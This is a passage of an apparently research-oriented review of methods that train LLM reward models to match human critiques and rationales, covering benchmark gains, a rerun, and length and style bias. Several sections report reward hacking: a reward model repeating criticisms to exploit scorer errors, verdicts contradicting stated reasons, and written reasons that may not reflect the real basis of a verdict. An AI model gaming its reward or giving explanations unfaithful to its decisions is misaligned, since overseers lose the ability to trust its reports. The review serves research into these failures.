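| EnGRICH | 1.25 to 1.33 | 1 | 1.5 |

The formulas reward different behavior. Moving the third reason up to second place would raise the Qwen team's reward to 0.50 and leave the others unchanged. Dropping two unmatched reasons would raise F1 to 0.57 and earn the RM-NLHF bonus. That bonus is especially hard to earn when the human critique identifies a fatal error, because the error becomes the only reference argument. A model that names the error can add one other core argument and keep the bonus, but a second would lower F1 to 0.5 and lose it.

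Average precision does not penalize unmatched reasons at the end of a list, and the Qwen team does not limit the list's length during training. A model can therefore add guesses at the bottom without lowering its reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded recall alone. Their model wrote too many criticisms, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

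The two formulas that multiply the two conditions or require both are also harsher when the reference is incomplete. A model that picks the right response for a valid reason the annotators didn't mention gets 0, the same as a model that picks the wrong response. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH always give a higher reward for a right verdict than for a wrong one.

Rewarding reasons also lets the model learn from more pairs. GRPO here compares eight judgments of the same pair, so if all eight verdicts are right, the model learns nothing from that pair under outcome-only training. A reward for reasons can still differ among the eight judgments. Some of the gains below may therefore come from using easy pairs, and outcome-only training on harder pairs might achieve part of them.

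### Stretching a few human critiques over many labels

Few preference datasets include human critiques, and all four groups get theirs from HelpSteer3. The Qwen team trains only on HelpSteer3, while the other three also use preference pairs that have labels but no critiques.

For RM-NLHF, Wang, Wang and colleagues had human critiques for 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs. They trained a second model, MetaRM, to read a pair and the reward model's critique of it, and to predict the reward that comparing that critique with a human one would have given. MetaRM then supplies the bonus on the other pairs. They keep training MetaRM alongside the reward model, because the reward model's critiques change during training and a frozen MetaRM becomes less accurate.

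They tested this by splitting HelpSteer3 in half and hiding the critiques in one half. Rewarding reasons in the half with critiques and only verdicts in the other worked worse than rewarding only verdicts in both. With a 7B Qwen base, average accuracy was 53.5% with the mixed rewards, 54.9% when a frozen MetaRM scored the half without critiques, and 55.5% when MetaRM kept learning. With an 8B Llama base, the corresponding figures were 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6%.

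R-Align uses reference rationales from Gemini 3 Pro where human ones are missing, so on most of its training data it teaches a reward model to match Gemini's reasons rather than human ones. Gemini was too expensive to check every critique during training, so Lai and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B for that. Its decisions agreed with Gemini's with an F1 of 0.84 to 0.91, depending on the dataset.

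EnGRICH uses 12,000 critiqued pairs and 48,000 with only labels. Li, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts the human critiques into lists of keypoints.
2. A rubric generator learns to write up to five keypoints for a pair without seeing the critique or the label.
3. A verifier learns to mark each keypoint as matched, missing or misstated in a given critique.
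4. The reward model trains on all 60,000 pairs, with the generator and verifier scoring its critiques.

The generator keeps learning during the last step. The keypoints it generates rank the reward model's eight critiques of a pair, and it gets a higher reward if critiques with the right verdict score above those with the wrong one. On pairs with a human critique, its ranking should also match the ranking from the human keypoints. Even on these pairs, the generated keypoints determine the reward model's reward, so the human critiques affect that reward only indirectly.

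EnGRICH also tries to make use of pairs on which all eight verdicts are wrong. It shows the reward model one of its failed critiques with the keypoints and the verifier's marks, and asks for a revision. The prompt does not reveal the label or that the verdict was wrong. If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed critique in training, and the reward model learns to produce the revision from the pair alone.

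Matching human reasons adds work during training. EnGRICH needs 32 verifier checks per pair because it scores eight critiques against each of four sets of keypoints. RM-NLHF makes each training step 26% longer for a 7B model and 17% longer for a 32B model, if scoring runs in parallel with generation. Neither method needs its helper models after training.

### Gains in the original experiments

The table compares each method with outcome-only training in its developers' own experiments. Each score is a simple average over the tests listed.

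| Method | Reward model | Tests | Outcome-only | With reasons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | seven preference sets | 61.6 | 63.4 | 1.9 |
| Rationale consistency | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 76.8 | 82.9 | 6.1 |
| Rationale consistency | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 80.3 | 84.6 | 4.3 |
| R-Align | Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, PPE | 75.3 | 75.5 | 0.2 |
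| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, PPE | 76.4 | 78.0 | 1.6 |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | seven benchmarks | 65.9 | 69.2 | 3.3 |
| EnGRICH | Gemma3-12B | seven benchmarks | 67.4 | 70.3 | 2.9 |

The RM-NLHF paper reports a larger gain. Wang, Wang and colleagues give an average of 64.8% for their 7B model, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but the model's seven test scores average 63.4%. The 64.8% is probably a misprint, since the other averages in the same comparison are correct. Their model still beats the outcome-only version on all seven tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

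The correction also weakens two of their other conclusions. They report that rewarding good reasons even when the verdict is wrong lowers the average score by 2.0 points, but with the corrected average the drop is 0.6. They also report that MetaRM scores 1.5 points higher when trained on HelpSteer3 alone than when label-only data is added, and took this as evidence that HelpSteer3's critiques transfer broadly. The corrected difference is 0.1 points.

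Most of the improvement still comes from labels. Outcome-only training raises the 7B base model's average by 9.4 points, and rewarding reasons raises it by another 1.9.

The Qwen team's gains are the largest and come mainly from JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the larger model's gain amounts to 22 more pairs judged correctly. On the much larger RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. The JudgeBench gains are surprising because its labels depend on which answer is objectively correct, while the reasons came from general human feedback.

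R-Align hardly changed the 8B model's accuracy but greatly improved its reasons. The model's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 34.6%, ten points lower than with outcome-only training. The 14B model's rate was 29.2%, nearly 18 points lower. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both training and testing, so some of this improvement may come from the models learning how Gemini explains a preference.

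### Gains in trained policies

Each group also trained policies with its reward models. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two 7B policies on Arena-Hard v2. Averaged over four judge models, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and the one trained with an outcome-only reward model won 39.4%. The margin was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and about 6 points with two of the other judges.

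They also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers. On 164 programming problems, the 7B model solved 77.1% with a single attempt. When the outcome-only reward model chose from eight attempts, the solve rate fell to 75.0%, slightly worse than picking at random. When RM-NLHF chose, it rose to 86.0%. The difference was much smaller on mathematics problems (67.6% against 66.0%).

The policy that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained with rationale consistency scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, and the outcome-only version scored 62.0%. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a reward model can overlook while still choosing the correct response.

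Lai and colleagues averaged policy scores across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and general conversation. With 8B reward models, the policy scored 59.7 with R-Align and 57.6 with outcome-only training. With 14B reward models, the scores were 61.7 and 59.4. Using untrained Qwen3-8B as the reward model gave a score of 58.1, slightly better than the 8B outcome-only model. However, the 8B R-Align model lowered scores by more than three points on two tests of instruction following and long conversations.

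These results are encouraging because four groups with different formulas all found an improvement. But none of them describes repeating the policy training, and reinforcement learning can give noticeably different policies from one run to the next.

### The October 2026 rerun

Li, Wang and colleagues used several methods to train the same two base models on data drawn from the same 60,000 pairs. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

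| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| DPO on right and wrong judgments | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Outcome-only (GRPO) | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The number of test pairs suggests a standard error of about half a point for each average. RM-NLHF and rationale consistency are therefore hard to distinguish from outcome-only training, while EnGRICH is clearly ahead. The policies show the same pattern. On creative writing, the policy scored 19.2 with the outcome-only reward model, 18.9 with rationale consistency, 19.7 with RM-NLHF and 21.4 with EnGRICH. The seven-point gain the Qwen team found on this kind of prompt did not reappear.

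The rerun is a poor test of rationale consistency because the two methods were trained on different amounts of data. Rationale consistency needs a human critique for every pair, so it used only the 12,000 critiqued pairs, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. It still matched the outcome-only result on Qwen3-4B, which could be evidence in its favour. Outcome-only training on the same 12,000 pairs would show whether rationale consistency helps. The Qwen team's original experiment used the same data for both methods.

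The rerun of RM-NLHF trained on all 60,000 pairs, but under very different conditions from the original. The original ran for 1,200 steps of 256 pairs, about five times as much training, and used base models that reason at length and could write up to 8,192 tokens. The rerun limited judgments to 2,048 tokens and switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode. Longer training may matter, because in a preliminary experiment the benefit of rewarding reasons became stable only after about 70 steps.

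The rerun also changed how much the reasons count. The original version of RM-NLHF divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If all eight verdicts are right and two judgments earn the bonus, those two score +1.73 and the rest −0.58, whatever the value of λ. The scores are the same when only two of the eight verdicts are right and no judgment earns the bonus. The rerun only subtracts the group average. With λ at 0.5, the bonus then produces scores of +0.375 and −0.125, half the +0.75 and −0.25 produced by two right verdicts without a bonus. EnGRICH was trained under the same rule and still improved, so this change cannot be the whole explanation.

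A team also tends to know its own method best. Li, Wang and colleagues chose the data and the shared settings, and they didn't tune each of the other methods separately. The rerun is good evidence that the earlier gains depend on the conditions, but weak evidence that the earlier methods don't work.

Training Qwen3-4B to imitate human critiques made it perform worse than leaving it untrained, although the same approach helped Gemma. Training on HelpSteer2 justifications similarly reduced performance slightly. Human reasons seem more useful as a standard for scoring a model's own critiques than as text to imitate.

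### How much do the human critiques contribute to EnGRICH?

Li, Wang and colleagues measured the value of human critiques by training EnGRICH with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 of them, using all 60,000 labels each time. More critiques led to higher accuracy, closer agreement with human reasons and more accurate keypoints, and even a small number helped. The verifier barely improved, so they suggest that an untrained model could be used instead.

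But each additional critique also adds input from Qwen3.7-Max, which turns it into keypoints and marks sample critiques for the verifier to learn from. The experiment cannot separate the annotators' contribution from that of this stronger model. A useful control would be to have Qwen3.7-Max write keypoints for the same pairs without seeing the human critiques.

Removing parts of EnGRICH shows where its advantage comes from. These are again averages over the seven benchmarks:

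| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| No revision of failed critiques | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| No reward for reasons | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Reasons used only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Rubric generator frozen before reward-model training | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Outcome-only training | 65.9 | 67.4 |

Without the revisions, the reward for reasons raises accuracy by about two points over outcome-only training, close to the corrected gain for RM-NLHF in its own paper. The revisions add about one more point.

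Freezing the rubric generator removes nearly all the benefit, even though the frozen generator has already learned from all 12,000 human critiques. It does not receive the later training, which uses only labels on four fifths of the pairs. The results fit two explanations. The human criteria may need to adapt as the reward model's critiques change, as with MetaRM. Alternatively, the generator may learn to write keypoints that favour the preferred response, which would indirectly teach the labels a second time.

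The version that uses reasons only on critiqued pairs resembles the mixed scheme that did worst for RM-NLHF. Here it beat outcome-only training by 1.3 points on one base model and matched it on the other, so mixing the two kinds of reward is not always harmful.

### Turning feedback into yes-or-no principles

RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), a 2025 method from NVIDIA, breaks human comments into principles that a response either satisfies or does not. A comment that some code works but is hard to read becomes "correct: yes" and "readable: no". The reward model learns to decide whether a response satisfies a given principle, so nobody has to compare one critique with another.

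In the comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, a 32B model trained to match whole lists of human reasons scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench. Their own best model reached a similar level without this training, scoring 87.1% and 82.0%. The comparison does not show which use of human feedback is better, because the scores differ by less than a percentage point on each benchmark and the two models were built on different base models.

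Wang, Wang and colleagues object that such a model needs someone to choose the principles in advance. Choosing them is easy for a database query, which should be valid and efficient, but hard for open conversation or role play. The principles also need weights. Suppose response A is accurate but rude and response B is polite but inaccurate, and each scores 1 on the principle it satisfies and 0 on the other. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for politeness, A leads by 0.6 and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a 65% chance of being preferred. Swapping the weights lowers that chance to 35%, so two judges who agree on every principle can still prefer different responses if they weight the principles differently.

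### Why rewarding reasons alone fails

The same problem arises when training rewards the reasons but not the verdict. The Qwen team tried this and got a model whose verdicts contradicted its reasons. The model received the same reward whichever response it chose, so it wasn't trained to draw the right conclusion.

The human checklists can't fill this gap, because they list problems with both responses but leave out which one the annotators preferred. In one HelpSteer3 example, a user asks which season of the television series *Continuum* shows people having their minds wiped for not paying taxes. The checklist lists an irrelevant plot point in Response 1. For Response 2, it lists invented plot details, an unsupported motive for the mind wipes and a lack of clarity. The annotators also stated that Response 1 is better, but the instructions for building the checklist required that statement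 to be removed. A model could therefore list all four problems, earn full marks for its reasons and still choose Response 2.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tried a milder version in which good reasons earned a bonus even when the verdict was wrong. Agreement with human critiques rose normally at first, then levelled off or declined. For label-only pairs, they also tried using MetaRM's prediction without checking the verdict against the label. This worked slightly better than the standard method with a Qwen base (55.8% against 55.5%) but worse with a Llama base (61.4% against 63.6%). On RewardBench 2, the Llama model's score fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

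Labels are easy to check and hard to fake, but a comparison of critiques can be wrong. GPT-5 mini, which scored the critiques for RM-NLHF, was right on 42 of 49 hand-labelled examples. A model trained for long enough will learn to exploit such errors. Even with F1 and a check on the verdict, the RM-NLHF model eventually learned to repeat the same criticism many times, and its critiques grew extremely long while its verdicts got worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues then told the scorer to give 0 to any critique that repeats itself. This removes the reward for repetition, but with longer training the model could learn to exploit other errors in the scoring.

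### Better judgment or better-looking reasons?

Training a reward model to match human reasons could improve the reasons it writes without changing how it chooses between responses. The model could learn to mention factual errors while still choosing the longer response, and its written reasons would then not show the real basis of its verdict. All four methods also check the verdict, but that check cannot detect this problem on pairs where the longer response is also the better one.

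Some of the Qwen team's results seem to reflect a change in how the model writes. After training with rationale consistency, 0.05% of its reasons were one-sided praise, compared with 62% after outcome-only training, and 98.7% cited specific evidence. The reference checklists consist entirely of specific criticisms, so the model may just have learned their format. Its rationale consistency rose by 0.12 on HelpSteer3, which supplied its training data, but by only 0.01 on creative writing judged by other annotators. Outcome-only training lowered the creative-writing figure by 0.07, so most of the benefit outside HelpSteer3 came from preventing a decline.

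Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether critiques had improved by measuring how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could revise answers with them. RM-NLHF selected two answers to each problem, and each reward model wrote a critique of them. Gemini then used the critique to produce a revised answer. On the programming problems, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques, compared with 82.3% with the outcome-only model's. Because RM-NLHF selected the answers in both cases, the gap suggests that its critiques were more useful, although it amounts to only eight of the 164 problems.

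The trained policies are evidence that rewarding reasons improved the reward models' verdicts too. Policies are trained only on the verdicts, so if rewarding reasons had changed only the critiques' wording, the policies should have been no better than with outcome-only training. They were better in all four original studies. Even the 8B R-Align model, which was no more accurate on benchmarks than its outcome-only counterpart, trained a policy that scored 2.1 points higher.

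A reward model trained to match human reasons may reach better verdicts without relying on the reasons it writes. Learning to describe factual errors could improve the features the model uses to judge, even if the critique itself has little influence on the final choice. The four groups' accuracy scores, revised answers and policy results cannot rule this out.

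## Do rationales reduce length and style bias?

Researchers have presented three different results as reduced bias: a policy writes shorter answers, a reward model stops favouring the longer of two equally good responses, or a critique mentions style less often. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a reward model that is biased towards short responses will also produce a policy that writes short answers. A reward model can also stop calling responses "comprehensive" and still choose the longer one, just as GPT-4o favoured answers with newer dates without mentioning the dates.

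Length bias in the strict sense is a preference between responses of equal quality, and researchers have measured it least:

| Method | Length of the policy's answers | Preference at equal quality | Style in the written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDPO | much shorter than with DPO | not measured | not measured |
| RM-NLHF | shorter than with outcome-only training | not measured | fewer words like "detailed" |
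| Rationale consistency | not reported | indirectly, through RM-Bench | fewer style-only reasons than with outcome-only training |
| R-Align | not reported; length penalty in every run | not measured | not measured separately |

### RDPO's shorter answers

Just and colleagues compared the average lengths of answers from DPO and RDPO policies on test prompts from Orca and UltraFeedback. They also tested the policies on TriviaQA, counting an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer. The lengths below are presumably all in characters, and the TriviaQA scores are percentages.

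| Training data | Length of preferred responses | Length, DPO | Length, RDPO | TriviaQA, DPO | TriviaQA, RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 2,021 | 364 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 2,066 | 1,299 | 31.5 | 33.1 |

On UltraFeedback, the RDPO policy's answers are almost exactly as long as the preferred responses, while the DPO policy's are 58% longer. This is consistent with rationales preventing DPO from exploiting length.

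The Orca results are harder to explain that way. Orca's preferred responses are shorter on average than its rejected ones, so there is no obvious way the labels would have trained DPO to produce such long answers. The DPO loss may be the cause, since it can make both responses in a pair less probable and shift the policy towards text unlike either. RDPO then overcorrected, producing answers less than half as long as the preferred responses. If it had only removed excess length, its answers should have been close to 784 characters long.

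The TriviaQA results are weak evidence that models trained with RDPO make fewer false statements. Just and colleagues suggest that longer answers leave more room for invented facts. But exact matching can also penalise a correct answer for its extra words, so a model that gives shorter answers may score higher without being more accurate. Neither explanation fits the sizes of the gains very well, because RDPO shortened answers far more on Orca than on UltraFeedback, yet its TriviaQA advantage was smaller on Orca (0.8 points) than on UltraFeedback (1.6 points).

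Some of the published answers show why a shorter answer isn't always better. One prompt asks for the model's opinion on Britain leaving the EU, asks again in different words, and then asks whether the two questions are the same. The DPO policy compares the questions in about 200 words and then gives an opinion, while the RDPO policy compares them in 75 words and gives none. Just and colleagues count the opinion against DPO, although the user had asked for one. In another example, the shorter answer is clearly better because the prompt asks for a tweet expressing a single sentiment and the DPO policy writes a tweet for every sentiment.

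### An old bias removed or a new one learned?

The general rationales seem to have trained the policy to write briefly. Just and colleagues publish three examples, including the rationales about Ajax and hormones, and all three criticise the losing response for saying too much. In the third, about an arithmetic problem on actors' pay, the criticism is that unnecessary details make the losing response "longer and less efficient". Just and colleagues observe that when rationales mention conciseness, answers become much shorter than those of both the DPO policy and the fine-tuned baseline. Because the baseline had learned to imitate the preferred responses, this reduction does more than undo DPO's wordiness.

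The judge, GPT-4o, makes the win rates hard to interpret. Language models used as judges often favour long answers, but GPT-4o was instructed to favour concise ones, and no one has measured which influence was stronger.

The evidence for a learned preference for brevity is mixed, because the RDPO policy does not always write short answers. Asked for an article, it wrote one about as long as the DPO policy's. Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 are more informative because they cover a whole benchmark. Just and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Orca pairs and measured the average length of their answers:

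| Model | Original | After DPO | After RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,632 | 1,627 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,899 | 1,759 | 1,750 |

DPO and RDPO answers differ in length by less than 1%, yet RDPO has the higher win rate, so shorter answers can't explain its advantage on this benchmark. There was also no length increase for rationales to reduce, because DPO itself made answers slightly shorter. The fivefold difference in the other experiment may depend on the prompts. Many Orca prompts call for a specific fact or a fixed format, for which a short answer is often enough.

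Just and colleagues could test the two explanations with policies they have already trained. In one experiment they negated the general rationales, which presumably turned praise of concision into criticism. If the policy trained on these negated rationales writes much longer answers, the wording of the rationales controls length. Detailed rationales offer a similar test, because some praise the winning response for its detail. In the published results, they do not compare answer lengths for different kinds of rationale.

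### Reward models trained to match reasons

The RM-NLHF results are stronger evidence on length because the judges had no special reason to favour short answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked average response length over 100 steps of policy training. The policy trained with RM-NLHF wrote shorter responses than the one trained with an outcome-only reward model, and it also won more comparisons according to all four judges. If those judges had the usual preference for longer responses, it would have favoured the other policy.

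Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from quality rather than verbosity. Their result supports this for the policy but does not show that the reward model is unbiased. RM-NLHF may favour long responses less than its outcome-only counterpart does, or it may have learned to dislike them, and either would shorten the policy's responses. They test the reward model on seven preference sets, but not on RM-Bench, which pits style against correctness.

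RM-NLHF's critiques also use words like "detailed" less often than the outcome-only model's, but this may not affect how the model chooses. *RewardExplainer* asked GPT-4o to name the behaviours that led a scalar reward model to score one response above another, then tested whether each behaviour affected the score by adding it to the losing response and removing it from the winning one. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, with the score rising when the behaviour was added and falling when it was removed. Explainers trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. These models explained another model's scores, so the rates may not apply to a reward model that explains its own verdict, but they are a reason not to infer a bias, or its absence, from the written reasons alone.

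In the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, outcome-only training increased the share of reasons based only on format, length or tone. Training with rationale consistency brought that share back to about its level before training. It had a much larger effect on several other flaws. For example, unsupported claims that one response is more correct almost disappeared.

So training to match human reasons seems to have kept stylistic reasons from becoming more common, without making them rarer than at the start. One likely explanation is that human annotators give stylistic reasons too. For example, the human checklist for the *Continuum* question says that Response 2 is "overly verbose and confusing", and a reward model earns credit for repeating this point.

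The checklists may also favour brevity because they list only problems. They include complaints about padding but leave out praise for thoroughness. Complaints about missing content partly offset this, but a reward model trained on these checklists is still trained more to detect excess than to recognise useful detail.

### R-Align's separate length control

The R-Align experiments cannot show what rationales do to answer length, because Lai and colleagues used a strict length penalty in every policy run. Another model wrote a reference answer to each prompt. The policy earned +1 if the reward model preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. Any answer over the length limit earned −1, even if the reward model preferred it.

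The limit depends on the length of the reference. An answer can be up to 60% longer than a reference of 150 units or fewer, and up to 40% longer than one of 2,000 or more. Between those lengths, the percentage falls gradually, so the limit for a reference of 1,000 units is about 1,510. The count leaves out the policy's private reasoning before the answer.

All runs used the same penalty, so the comparison between R-Align and outcome-only training is still fair. The penalty also makes it less likely that R-Align's better policies won by writing longer answers, though a policy could still have gained something by writing up to the limit. But it hides any difference in how strongly the reward models favour long answers. Lai and colleagues evidently did not rely on rationales alone to control length.

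The reference rationales may bring in a stylistic preference of their own, because Gemini's instructions list concision among the qualities to look for.

### Accuracy when style misleads

RM-Bench comes closest to a direct test of style bias. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy setting, the two styles match in the normal setting, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in the hard setting. A reward model biased toward elaborate style should do well in the easy setting and badly in the hard one.

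Wang, Liu and colleagues report RM-Bench results by subject and not by difficulty:

| Subject | 14B, outcome-only | 14B, with reasons | 30B, outcome-only | 30B, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 72.3 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics | 92.6 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Code | 77.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| Safety | 91.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |

The gains on chat, 3.4 and 6.2 points, are the most relevant to style bias, because a model can't usually settle a chat question by calculation. They are consistent with the claim that human reasons make a reward model rely more on content. But a model would also improve overall if it got better at spotting errors, even if style influenced it as much as before.

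The split by difficulty would help, because reward models with the same overall score can differ greatly in style bias. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the split for a dozen published scalar models. Two of them, URM and Skywork-Reward, score 70.0% and 70.1% overall, but in the hard setting URM scores 53.0% and Skywork-Reward scores 46.6%, which is below chance. If rationales reduce style bias, accuracy should rise mostly in the hard setting, and it might even fall in the easy setting because style would no longer help.

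A high RM-Bench score also doesn't prove that a critique-writing model resists style. The 14B model trained with reasons beats the best 8B scalar model in the list by Ye, Zheng and Zhang by about 25 points on both mathematics and code, where a critique-writing model can work out the answer for itself. It leads by only five points on chat and is about a point behind on safety. The two models also differ in size and training data, so even the five-point lead on chat may not come from critiques.

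Con-J provides more direct evidence. Its developers deliberately biased the training data and found that rationales made the model less susceptible to the bias. But an artificial bias may be easier to resist than the ones already in preference data, which are often correlated with real quality.

### Direct remedies

Developers can also reduce length bias without rationales. Length-regularized DPO, a method from 2024 that Just and colleagues mention but do not test, subtracts α times a response's length from its reward. It is usually called R-DPO, which is easily confused with RDPO. If A is the preferred response and |A| its length, the loss becomes

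loss = −log σ( β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] + α(|A| − |B|) ).

In the earlier DPO example, the margin inside σ was 0.5. Suppose α is 0.001 per character and the preferred response is 181 characters longer, the average difference in UltraFeedback. The margin rises to 0.68, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.38 to 0.34. If the preferred response is 181 characters shorter, the weight rises from 0.38 to 0.42. The policy learns less from pairs where length could explain the preference and more from pairs where the shorter response won. This method needs no written rationales, but the developer has to choose α, and the method does not correct for formatting or tone.

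Ye, Zheng and Zhang's method, PRISM, deals with several such features at once in a scalar reward model. They measure each response's length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, feature)².

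K is close to 1 if the two responses are alike on the measured features and close to 0 if they differ greatly. Subtracting K makes training put more emphasis on pairs that those features can't explain. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and each feature across a batch of responses. One of the features that GPT-4o rates is helpfulness, which is an odd choice because a good reward should be correlated with it.

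On RM-Bench, an ordinary scalar model's rewards were strongly correlated with length, while PRISM's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero. Yet PRISM's accuracy drops about as much as Skywork-Reward's when style becomes misleading:

| Scalar reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 |
| OffsetBias | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 34.4 |
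| Skywork-Reward | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| PRISM | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

A correlation of zero does not rule out a preference for longer answers to the same question. Suppose a reward model gives 2.25 to a 200-character answer and 3.25 to a 400-character answer to an easy question. For a harder question, it gives 2 to a 1,000-character answer and 3 to a 1,200-character answer. Reward and length are uncorrelated across the four answers, but the longer answer to each question gets the higher reward. PRISM's features also don't include formatting, which is one of the ways RM-Bench makes a wrong answer look better. PRISM is more accurate than the other three models in the easy and normal settings, so it may be a better reward model without being less sensitive to style.

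Counterfactual training changes the data instead of the loss. OffsetBias, which used training data designed to counter known biases, has a smaller drop than Skywork-Reward. The developers of *RewardExplainer* use explanations to decide which counterfactual data to create:

1. The explainer lists behaviours that seem to raise a reward model's scores, and the researchers pick out those unrelated to quality.
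2. A language model adds one such behaviour to the rejected response of a human-labelled pair and changes as little else as possible.
3. The researchers check that the preferred response is still better, then train the reward model on the new pair with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

This method reportedly reduces reward hacking and largely preserves the model's general accuracy. The rationales help find the bias, but the model learns to resist it from ordinary labels. This may be a better use of rationales than having the reward model imitate them.

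No head-to-head test shows whether rationales or direct remedies work better. Just and colleagues compare RDPO with plain DPO but not with length-regularized DPO. Ye, Zheng and Zhang compare PRISM with scalar models and prompted judges, none of them trained on rationales. The Qwen team's RM-Bench results come from larger models with different training data, so they can't answer the question either.

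### An experiment that would settle the matter

The test would need pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths. Researchers could take a good and a worse answer to each of 2,000 prompts and have a language model write a short and a long version of each answer. People would check that both versions make the same claims. They would also choose between the two versions, because the shorter one is sometimes better and a reward model shouldn't necessarily score them equally.

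The researchers would then train the same starting model on the same preference pairs in six ways:

- with labels alone;
- with labels and a sentence that only restates the label;
- with rationales that discuss only content;
- with rationales that also praise concision;
- with rationales that also praise thoroughness;
- with labels and a direct correction for length.

The main measure would be how often each reward model prefers the long version of the same answer, compared with how often people do. Suppose people choose the long version 45% of the time and the model trained on labels alone chooses it 60% of the time. If rationales reduce length bias, all three kinds should bring the model closer to 45%. If the model learns whatever style the rationales praise, praise of concision should push it below 45% and praise of thoroughness should keep it at 60% or above. With 2,000 prompts, a five-point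 difference between two models would be about three standard errors. Several training runs per method would show how much of that difference was due to random variation between runs.

Researchers could get a second measure by pairing better and worse answers of different lengths. A less biased model should lose less accuracy when the worse answer is longer. Researchers could also count how often critiques mention length and check whether that count predicts either measure.

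A cheaper experiment would partly answer the question for policies. Researchers could adjust α in length-regularized DPO until its answers to the Orca prompts averaged 364 characters, the same as RDPO's, and ask people which method's answers they prefer. If the two methods tied, RDPO's advantage over plain DPO on those prompts would probably come mostly from brevity, which a developer can get without paying for rationales.

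## What do policies learn from a reward model that explains itself?

A policy trains only on the verdicts, so bad reasons in a critique can harm it only if they come with wrong verdicts on the answers the policy learns to write. Benchmarks are poor at revealing these errors because their responses come from other models and do not change as the policy trains. The studies below trained policies and then checked the results with a separate measure.

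### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately with two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy scores are within 0.6 points of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE. But RRM-32B is spuriously correct far more often (59% against 40% on HelpSteer3).

The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks also rose, from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B, the policy's average score across general conversation, science, code and instruction following collapsed.

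Lai and colleagues believe that the policy learned to produce the superficial features that RRM-32B rewards. Excess length is an unlikely cause, because every run penalised long answers. But they publish no answers from the collapsed policy, so what it learned to write is unclear. The two reward models also differ in size, base model and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. With only one policy run per reward model, the comparison shows that equally accurate reward models can lead to very different policies, but not that the reasons caused the difference.

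They then looked for a benchmark score that predicts policy quality. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which a reward model gives both the right verdict and matching reasons. On HelpSteer3, it had a correlation of 0.947 with the average score of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone.

These correlations are based on only seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly influences them because its policy did so badly. The last two columns below exclude it and are calculated from the published scores of the other six.

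| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, six | Fidelity, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

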